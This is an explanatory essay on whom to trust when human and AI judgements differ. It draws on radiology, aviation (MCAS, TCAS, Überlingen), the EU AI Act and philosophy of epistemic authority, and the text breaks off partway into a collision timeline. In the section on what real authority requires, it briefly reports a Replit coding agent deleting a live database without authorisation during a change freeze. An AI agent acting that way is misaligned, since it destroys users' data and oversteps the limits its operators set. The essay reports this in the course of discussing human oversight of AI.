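# Human or machine: whom to trust when their judgements differ

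## What it means for a person and a machine to disagree

Doctors, pilots, drivers, judges and office workers increasingly make decisions with an AI system's output in front of them. A disagreement arises when the person and the machine give different answers to the same question and someone has to act on one of them. Calling this a disagreement implies nothing about whether machines have beliefs, and Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) give the same caution in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

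A radiologist can read a CT scan of the head as normal while software running on the same images flags a bleed inside the skull. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reproduces a scan, taken after a fall, on which the software outlined a bleed that the radiologist's report had left out. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes another head scan that the final report wrongly called normal and the software read correctly. But in that study the software also raised 46 false alarms and missed 11 bleeds, so a radiologist can't just accept every flag.

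A radiologist can cause serious harm by dismissing an AI's correct flag or by accepting a false one. In a mock-trial scenario from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the radiologist dismisses a correct flag, and the patient receives a blood thinner and then suffers irreversible brain damage. Accepting a false flag may lead doctors to withhold clot-dissolving treatment from a stroke patient who needs it.

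### Three questions in one

"Whom should we trust?" mixes three questions about this scan: whose answer is more likely to be right (accuracy), who has the power to decide which answer the hospital acts on (authority), and who is accountable for the result if the patient comes to harm (responsibility).

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. This gives them authority, but it does not mean they are more accurate than the system, and sometimes they aren't. In 2015 a person with authority over the computerised safety system on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, wrongly overruled it, and five people suffered serious injuries. Pozzi and colleagues use the accident as a warning about overruling computers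 in medicine.

People can be held responsible for decisions they had no power to change. A hospital could order its radiologists to accept every flag the software raises and still hold them to account for what followed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that mock jurors judge a radiologist's miss more leniently once they learn how often the software errs.

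Philosophers also use "authority" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the power to decide. Pozzi and colleagues, following the philosopher Arnon Keren, define an epistemic authority as someone whose word gives you a reason to stop weighing the other evidence yourself. A radiologist can treat the software's flag as evidence, and look again at that corner of the scan, without granting the software this kind of authority.

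### Machines that advise and machines that act

The bleed-detection software mostly advises. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product, Aidoc, in Geneva. Aidoc notifies the radiologist of a suspected bleed and can move the scan up the reading list, but the radiologist still writes the report. Overruling such a machine just means acting against its answer.

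Other machines, such as the rollercoaster's safety system, act unless someone stops them. A camera on automatic sets its own exposure, and experienced photographers override it on snowy landscapes, where it tends to err. Overruling these machines means stopping or reversing something already under way. If a photographer can't decide, the camera's setting stands, whereas a radiologist's indecision means that no report goes out.

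Some machines act before anyone can intervene. An airbag inflates before the driver can judge whether it should. Screening software for diabetic eye disease works more slowly, but its result can also stand alone, with no clinician reading the same images. Pozzi and colleagues regard such stand-alone uses as the exception in medicine. People can disagree with these machines only before anyone switches them on or after they have acted, so the practical question is whether to use them at all.

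Most research on how people rely on AI concerns machines that give advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found three competing definitions of good reliance, all of which assume that the person receives advice and then makes the final decision. Applying findings from this research to cars and cockpits therefore requires care.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

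Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. For example, a clerk may distrust a system but follow its advice because the job requires it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. In radiology, for example, it can lead a radiologist to skim a scan because the software flagged nothing. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's answer even when it is more reliable than one's own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term. Its participants often preferred a human forecaster to a statistical algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, because they lost confidence in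 the algorithm faster than in the human when both made the same mistake. People also follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) calls algorithm appreciation. Which of these tendencies people show depends on the setting.

These terms all describe habits, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove any of them. A radiologist who carefully studies a machine's false alarm and then accepts it has made an error but hasn't shown automation bias.

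Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This is a sensible goal, but as a standard for judging people it can fault them for outcomes they could not have predicted. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, but one defaults and the other repays. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have overruled the machine on the first loan and followed it on the second, though the officer had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, and call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever party they can expect to do better, even if that party turns out to be wrong. The usual definition is still useful for scoring a long run of cases, but it is a poor basis for blaming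 someone for a single decision.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the machine's answer, given that the person's own answer was different. If a radiologist and the software both classify a scan as normal, their agreement does not count as reliance.

### A worked example: 1,000 cases

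Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 90% right and the person 80%, and their errors are independent, so one getting a question wrong doesn't change the other's chance of getting it wrong. Both are then right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the questions, and the remaining figures can be calculated in the same way.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
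|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The person and the machine disagree in 180 + 80 = 260 cases. Each case has only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right in 180 of the 260, or 69%. Someone who always chose correctly between them would get 720 + 180 + 80 = 980 cases right, or 98%. No rule for handling disagreements can correct the other 20, because in those cases the person and the machine agree on the wrong answer.

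Disagreement is also a sign that the machine is more likely than usual to be wrong. When the person and the machine agree, they are right 97% of the time (720 of 740). When they disagree, the machine's error rate is 31%, compared with its usual 10%.

Now let the person see the machine's answers and overrule some of them. The machine alone scores 900. Each time the person overrules a wrong answer they rescue a case, and each time they overrule a right answer they spoil one:

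cases right = 900 + rescued − spoiled

Overruling the machine can correct at most 80 of its mistakes and can replace up to 180 of its correct answers with wrong ones. It beats the machine alone only if the person corrects more answers than they make wrong. A person who always insists on their own answer ends up back at 800 correct answers, and tossing a coin over every disagreement gives 850. A person who catches half of the machine's mistakes in the disputed cases corrects 40, so they improve on the machine only if they reject fewer than 40 of its correct answers there, or less than 22%. For overruling to help, the person must be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule the machine in a disputed case when it is wrong as when it is right.

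Overruling the machine the right number of times does not guarantee a good result either. If a person follows it in a random 180 of the 260 disagreements, they correct about 25 of its errors but overturn about 55 of its correct answers. Their accuracy is then 87%, worse than the machine alone. With the same number of overrides, perfect choices would give 98% and the worst possible choices 82%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) derives a similar range for a weaker machine. If the AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into the loss from following the machine too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

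In their framework, a person who knows only the two accuracy rates can do no better than follow the machine in all 260 disagreements and score 90%. To score higher, up to 98%, the person must be able to tell from the case itself which disagreements are the machine's mistakes. People may well lack that ability. In an experiment on used-car prices reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), participants spoiled 20.8% of all trials and rescued 9.7%.

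### Where real cases depart from the example

A person and a machine can correct fewer of each other's mistakes when they tend to err on the same cases. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three programs over 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. The first radiologist to read the scans missed 24 bleeds and the best program missed 17. If those errors had been independent, the radiologist and the program would have missed about two of the same bleeds. They missed seven of the same bleeds, presumably because a faint bleed is hard for anyone to see.

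When Järlevi and colleagues combined this radiologist with the best program, the share of bleeds found rose from 86% to 96% with no extra false alarms. They assumed a radiologist who accepts every true flag and dismisses every false one, like the perfect chooser in the 1,000 cases, and they present the result as an upper bound.

The direction of a disagreement also matters. The radiologist in the opening case needs to know how often the software is right when it flags a bleed that the radiologist hasn't seen, and overall accuracy can be a bad guide to that. In Stockholm the best program correctly flagged 17 bleeds that the first reader had missed. It also raised 39 false alarms, at least 18 of them on scans that this reader had called normal, so it was right in less than half of such disagreements.

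In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues found a far more lopsided pattern with the same company's product. The software was right on about 93% of 2,153 scans. It flagged six of the twelve bleeds that trainee radiologists had missed, but raised 101 false alarms, nearly all on scans the trainees had correctly read as normal. When it flagged a bleed and the trainee did not report one, it was right about 6% of the time. The researchers judged both against a senior radiologist's final report, written without access to the software's output. This could in principle favour the humans, but a later check of the flagged images found no bleed that the senior radiologists had missed. Even a 6% chance of a bleed justifies a second look at the scan, but it is a weak reason to change the report without one.

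Some disagreements have no single right answer. Whether to give blood thinners to a frail patient with a small clot and a history of bleeding depends on how that patient weighs the risks, and the doctor and the machine may each be partly right. Counting rescued and spoiled decisions works cleanly only where it eventually becomes clear who was correct.

### Four views on who should prevail

One view is that the person should have the last word, even when the machine has the better record. Another is that whichever is more accurate should decide. A third is that the disagreement should go to a second person or trigger a safe default, an action chosen in advance to limit harm until it is resolved. The fourth is that there should be no general rule, and that who decides should depend on the kind of case, the stakes and the information available to each.

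## The view that the person should have the last word

People who hold this view need not think humans are more accurate than machines. The doctors Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defended it in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records, and they expect it to keep improving. They would still leave the choice of treatment to a clinician, however good the machine's diagnoses become.

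### Why a less accurate person might still decide

One reason is that the person may know things nobody gave the machine. A doctor may know that a patient lives alone, or stopped taking a drug last month because of its side effects, when neither fact is in the record the software uses. In the 1,000 cases earlier, a person who knew only the two accuracy rates could not beat the machine. Private facts could help the person do better, because they bear on the particular case and the machine's answer doesn't reflect them.

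Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a related result about automated checks on AI systems. Suppose two situations leave identical records, but the system has kept to its goal in one and strayed from it in the other. A checker that reads only the record must give the same verdict both times, so one of its verdicts is wrong. Adding more checkers that read the same record doesn't help. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

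But a sensor or a database can also supply the outside information, and Li and colleagues accept that designers can automate such checks after validating them. A hospital could also give the software the missing facts. So the argument is strongest where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. The same argument can also be a reason to trust the machine, for example when the software has read ten years of a patient's notes and the doctor has only seen the patient for ten minutes.

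A second argument is about values. Parsons and Rodman point out that once the diagnosis is known, someone still has to choose which risks the patient should accept. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine." Doctors often see patients with several illnesses and difficult home lives, but clinical trials mostly study patients unlike them, and a patient's goals may differ from the outcome a trial measured.

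This argument covers only disagreements that involve values. A radiologist's values have no bearing on whether a scan shows a bleed, which is a question of fact. The decision to operate on the bleed depends partly on values, but they are the patient's. The argument therefore supports the doctor's authority only so far as the doctor finds out what the patient wants and acts on it.

People who hold this view also doubt that a machine will stay as accurate in new conditions, since its accuracy was measured on the cases its testers used. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models that did equally well on ordinary test data behaved differently under stress tests imitating real use. In other experiments they cite, systems trained to navigate still did so skilfully when their surroundings changed, but pursued the wrong goal. A person on the spot may notice that conditions have changed. But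 people also cope badly with unfamiliar conditions, so they help only to the extent that they fail in different cases from the machine.

Parsons and Rodman's main argument is accountability. They describe the clinician's lasting role as taking responsibility for the risk of a decision made under uncertainty and answering for what follows. In their view, a doctor who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that bears no consequences. A patient can also ask the doctor for reasons and hold the doctor to the answer.

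Having something to lose doesn't always improve a decision, though. Doctors who fear a lawsuit sometimes order tests that the patient doesn't need. A company can also answer for a machine's decisions, by paying compensation or withdrawing the product, without anyone reviewing each case. But it can't easily explain to a particular patient why this treatment was worth the risk.

### Doctors and the licence to practise

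In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US organisation of doctors, announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The AMA presented the policy as clarifying the technology's boundaries, and in a press release it distinguished between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine. A medical licence is a US state's permission to practise, which a state board can take away from a doctor who practises badly. If only people can hold licences, there is always someone the board can discipline.

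The association had taken related positions earlier in the year. In June, the AMA announced, its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist with clinical decisions and insurers' coverage decisions but not make them autonomously. In October, as Bruce reported in *AMA* (2026), it published a framework under which agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, must earn clinical authority through evidence. This framework is in some tension with reserving authority permanently for people, because if evidence can earn a machine authority over some tasks, then accuracy counts towards authority. One way to reconcile the two is to let a machine earn authority over particular tasks while a licensed person remains answerable for the patient.

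The AMA represents the profession whose work is at stake, so its support is weak evidence for the view. The view also has opponents within medicine. In August 2026 the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors argued in *JAMA*, the association's own journal, that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied by questioning whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. This concedes a lot, because if diagnosis is only a test, a machine could take it over, and the doctor's authority would begin with deciding what to do next. Parsons and Rodman put the boundary in roughly the same place.

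### Pilots and the EU's AI Act

US aviation law reflects this view. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any flight rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then ask the pilot for a written report.

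A companion rule for US airlines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the captain full control and authority, "without limitation", over the other crew members. These rules determine which person is in command, but they don't require the aircraft's software to give way to the pilot. Some aircraft are designed so that it doesn't. In normal operation, for instance, the flight computers on modern Airbus jets stop a pilot from pulling the nose up into a stall.

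Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the design of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety-related AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the article's five paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the organisation using it, or do both.

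Paragraph 4 has the most practical detail. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- (a) understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
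- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Paragraph 5 adds that, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

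Points (a) to (c) are mostly about what the overseer knows, and points (d) and (e) about what the overseer can do. Article 14 has no test for when overruling is justified, so a person could meet all its requirements and still overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

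### The Boeing 737 MAX

Having final authority does not always give a person control in practice. The captains of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had that authority under international rules much like the American one, but neither could keep control of the aircraft, and both flights crashed.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with the nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grew too large while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, an adjustment pilots call trim. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only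 one on each flight. Boeing's pilot manuals didn't explain the system.

MCAS could push the nose down for nearly ten seconds at a time. The pilot could interrupt it with thumb switches on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the column stopped other automatic nose-down trim on the 737, but it didn't stop MCAS.

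On 29 October 2018 Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. The captain's column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, began to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook for a procedure. The captain then handed over the controls. The first officer's corrections were too small to undo each push, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

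Another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser with two switches, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta safely. Their maintenance entry didn't mention the switches, so the next crew couldn't learn the fix from it.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use those switches. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew trimmed part of the way back and then cut the power, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches while the stabiliser was still tilted towards nose-down. That left only a hand wheel, which they couldn't move, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that the load on the tail was too great. About two and a half minutes later they apparently switched the power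 back on and made two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about whether the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS for making it unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including managing their speed.

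Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months before the FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and the redesign limits how far it can trim, so a pilot who disagrees can counter it by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required revised procedures and simulator training.

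The crashes are strong evidence that a legal right to the last word is not enough without the means to use it. They are poor evidence that people generally judge better than machines. MCAS was simple automation that applied a fixed rule to a false reading, and the aircraft carried a second sensor that could have exposed the error. An AI system that draws on many sources may be right in most of its disagreements with people. Part of the remedy was also to improve the automation, which now detects the sensor fault. Flights on which automation prevents a pilot's mistake don't appear in crash investigations.

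### What real authority requires

The obvious objection is that the person may have the last word in name only. They may approve whatever the machine produces, and their signature may then shield a faulty system from scrutiny. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* says people repeat the phrase "human in the loop" for comfort, without asking whether that human can decide wisely when the model's output doesn't fit the situation. Parsons and Rodman accept part of the objection. They hold that a clinician really owns a decision only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a doctor who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day without reading the notes doesn't have the last word.

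Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a way to check whether a person's authority is real. To be in control, someone must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including enough time to react. Li and colleagues similarly hold that whoever signs off on a system's work needs evidence, time and the power to act. The person also needs the competence to use them.

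Boeing's engineers misjudged the time pilots would need. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the MAX's certification had relied on pilots responding to such a fault within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In hospitals, pressure on time comes from workload. In *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference*, Whyte told Southwick (2026) that no physician had reported getting more time with patients after a health system introduced AI tools, and that they got other tasks instead. If a hospital uses the time AI saves to add cases, its doctors will have less time to check each answer.

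With AI systems that carry out long tasks, the person also has to check often enough. Li and colleagues suppose that each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were, and that the organisation wants a whole stretch of steps to be correct with probability at least τ (tau). The longest stretch between checks is then

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If each step is 95% reliable and the organisation accepts a 50% chance that a stretch contains an error, the answer is 13 steps. After 14 steps, the guaranteed chance that everything is correct falls just below half. The values are only illustrative, but they show how quickly small errors accumulate. Li and colleagues also want a check before any step that nobody can undo. They cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation, during a period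 when changes were supposed to be frozen. The right to overrule the agent the next morning would have been worth very little.

A person needs information about the machine as well as the case. The Lion Air crew had many cockpit warnings but no description of the system that was pushing the nose down. A radiologist who sees only the word "bleed" on a screen has a milder version of the same problem. Software that marks the suspicious area gives the radiologist something to check.

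Competence is harder to secure, because using the machine can weaken it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, and Li and colleagues apply the idea to AI. Automation takes over the routine work that used to give operators practice, but leaves them the hardest cases. A more reliable machine gives its overseer less practice at spotting errors, so a hospital or airline that wants a competent person in charge has to keep paying for training that seems unnecessary on most days. Some lawmakers have begun to treat competence as part of authority. Malaysia's proposed right to human review, for example, would require a reviewer with both the authority and competence to overrule the machine, according to the World Economic Forum.

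The power to stop a machine isn't enough if stopping it leaves the person in danger. The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS, but they couldn't undo what it had already done. Article 14 addresses this problem by requiring that a stopped system come to rest in a safe state. An employer can also take away most of the person's power to stop a machine without changing the controls, for instance when a manager punishes an office worker for every override.

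People can exercise authority over a machine as fast as an airbag only in advance, for example by setting when it should fire. Li and colleagues defend human authority mainly at that earlier stage. They regard human judgement as indispensable in setting and revising a system's goals and standards, but let machines do the routine work and much of the checking. This position is more modest than giving a person the last word in every disagreement, and it would let a hospital decide in advance that the software's answer will stand for some scans.

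## The view that the more accurate machine should prevail

People who hold this view think a hospital whose software reads head scans more accurately than its radiologists should act on the software's answer whenever the two disagree. A radiologist could still sign the report and be accountable to the patient for it, but shouldn't change the software's answer just because it looks wrong. This view rests on a long line of psychological evidence and a short philosophical argument.

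### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do. A clinician can weigh the facts about the person mentally, or a clerk can enter them into a formula built from past cases. The forecasts included whether a student would get good grades or a prisoner would break parole. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that made the comparison, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

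William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They were clearly more accurate in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. Usually, then, the formula was either about as accurate as the experts or modestly better. Most of these formulas were very simple. Part of their advantage is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a tired clinician may not.

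### The track-record argument

These studies show whether people or machines predict better alone, but not what a person should do on learning that the machine has the better record. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a book about political authority. He argued that if an adviser is right more often than you are on some kind of question, you will do better in the long run by following the adviser every time than by giving the adviser's view extra weight but going your own way whenever you feel sure enough. This is because each time you go your own way, you rely on the less reliable of the two sources.

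Raz concluded that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. One of his examples is an arbitrator, who rules after weighing both sides' arguments. A party who then weighs the ruling against those same arguments counts them twice. Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

The 1,000 cases from earlier fit this argument, since a person who couldn't tell which disagreements were the machine's mistakes did best by following it every time. The argument is weaker for numerical estimates. Suppose a machine's house valuations have a typical error (standard deviation) of £10,000 and a human valuer's have one of £20,000. Neither tends to value houses too high or too low, and their errors are independent. An average that gives the machine 80% of the weight and the valuer 20% has a typical error of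 about £8,900, less than the machine's alone. With equal weights, the error rises to about £11,200. So a less accurate judgement can improve a more accurate one, provided it gets a small, fixed weight. But a bank could do this averaging by formula, so it is no reason to give the valuer the final decision.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). Doctors already have a duty to use the best sources of knowledge available. If an AI system comes to outperform them, the same duty would require them to rely on it. Bjerring and Busch saw this as a problem because, when nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the doctor can't give the patient the reasons that an informed choice requires.

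### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would overrule the formula.

The example is persuasive because anyone can check the new fact, it almost settles the question, and it is too rare for the formula to have taken it into account. A doctor's sense that a patient "doesn't look like a typical case" has none of these unusual features.

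In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl replied that clinicians who are free to depart from the formula find exceptions too often, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this pattern, since its participants worsened about twice as many answers as they improved.

A small number of false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 predictions right, and 20 of its 100 errors are real broken legs. Someone who overrules it in exactly those 20 cases raises the score to 920. If they also overrule it in 50 other cases, chosen no better than by chance, they change about 46 right answers to wrong and correct about 4 errors, so the score falls to 878. With 20 real broken legs, the person can make up to 23 false exceptions before they do worse than the formula.

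This reply concerns how people behave when they can overrule the machine freely, so an organisation can partly avoid the problem by restricting when they can do so. A hospital could let radiologists overrule the software only if they write down a reason that a colleague can check, such as metal in the skull that distorted the image. Better software also takes in more of the facts, which leaves fewer exceptions for people to find.

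### Preemptionism and three objections

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) states the view most explicitly and then rejects it. On this account, some AI systems are reliable enough to count as "artificial epistemic authorities", whether or not they have beliefs. AI preemptionism holds that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. A radiologist who follows it believes the software's answer without weighing it against their own reading of the scan. Lange argues that people should instead weigh the output together with their own reasons.

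Lange raises three objections that philosophers had already made against deferring to human experts, and argues that each is stronger against deferring to AI.

One concern is that the machine's mistakes may go unnoticed. Any authority can be wrong or lack a fact that the user has. An AI system's impressive record and hidden reasoning encourage people to assume that it has already taken their facts into account. Lange thinks this could leave them worse off than if they had deferred to a human expert, whose errors are easier to detect.

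A preemptionist can reply that the machine's record already includes the errors it made because it lacked a relevant fact. If it is right 90% of the time with those errors counted, someone who is right 80% of the time still does better by following it. This holds only if the machine is used in conditions like those in which it was tested.

Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones, which suggests another reply. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The error may be tiny, but it is obvious, whereas an error of thousands in another total may be impossible to detect without redoing the sum. A person could therefore defer to a machine in general and still reject answers that are clearly wrong, such as a brain bleed flagged on a scan of a knee. Raz left open whether authority has this limit. The reply doesn't help with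 wrong answers that look plausible, which are the ones Lange worries about.

Another objection is that deference can entrench misplaced trust. Jennifer Lackey pointed out that people in a corrupt community may have learned to trust the wrong authorities. If they set aside their own reasons, they lose the doubts that might have led them to stop trusting those authorities. Lange adds that algorithms can shape what people see without their noticing, and that AI systems rarely show the hesitation or incoherence that exposes a bad human authority.

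Preemptionism tells people to defer only to authorities that really are more reliable, which a cult leader isn't, but that is little help to followers who can't tell the difference. A better reply to the objection is that weighing their own reasons may not help them much either, since many of those reasons came from the leader's community. They need someone outside it to check the leader's claims against what happens. Bleed-detection software can be checked this way, because later scans and the patient's recovery show whether it was right. The objection still holds for a chatbot's advice on politics or how to live, because that advice is much harder to check.

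The remaining objection is that people who defer to a machine lose their own grounds for what they believe. A doctor who replaces their reasoning with a machine's unexplained verdict can't say what the diagnosis is based on, and may not notice when new symptoms don't fit it. With a human specialist, the doctor can usually ask for reasons. Lange also expects doctors who always defer to lose their skills.

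The preemptionist can reply that people who defer can still form their own judgements. Raz held that authority excludes acting on one's own reasons, but not thinking about them. A radiologist could write down their own reading before seeing the software's, and the hospital could then act on the software's. The radiologist would stay in practice, and the hospital could keep checking whether the software was still more accurate. But this takes as much of the radiologist's time as having no software, and people may grow careless about readings that never affect the decision.

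Even if these replies succeed, the view applies only to machines with an established record of accuracy. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify, although some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

### How TCAS works

Aviation has already adopted a rule of this kind. Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), called ACAS in international rules, which is ordinary automation and works independently of air traffic controllers.

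The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains the method. Nearly every large aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals. TCAS sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, direction, altitude and closing speed. It estimates the time until each aircraft is at its closest, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed, and updates this estimate every second.

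TCAS can give two kinds of alert if aircraft are likely to pass too close vertically. Above 20,000 feet, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") comes about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to respond, but should not manoeuvre on this alert alone. A resolution advisory comes at about 35 seconds and is an order to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots should start to respond within five seconds.

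When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio before giving these orders, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each order is safe on the assumption that the other crew will obey theirs. If the gap isn't growing fast enough, TCAS can order a steeper climb or descent, or in some cases reverse the orders.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Both had working TCAS.

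A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years, which left the controller covering two workstations alone. The controller was also busy with a delayed flight landing elsewhere. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens but couldn't get through to Zurich.

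The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what followed.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
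|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
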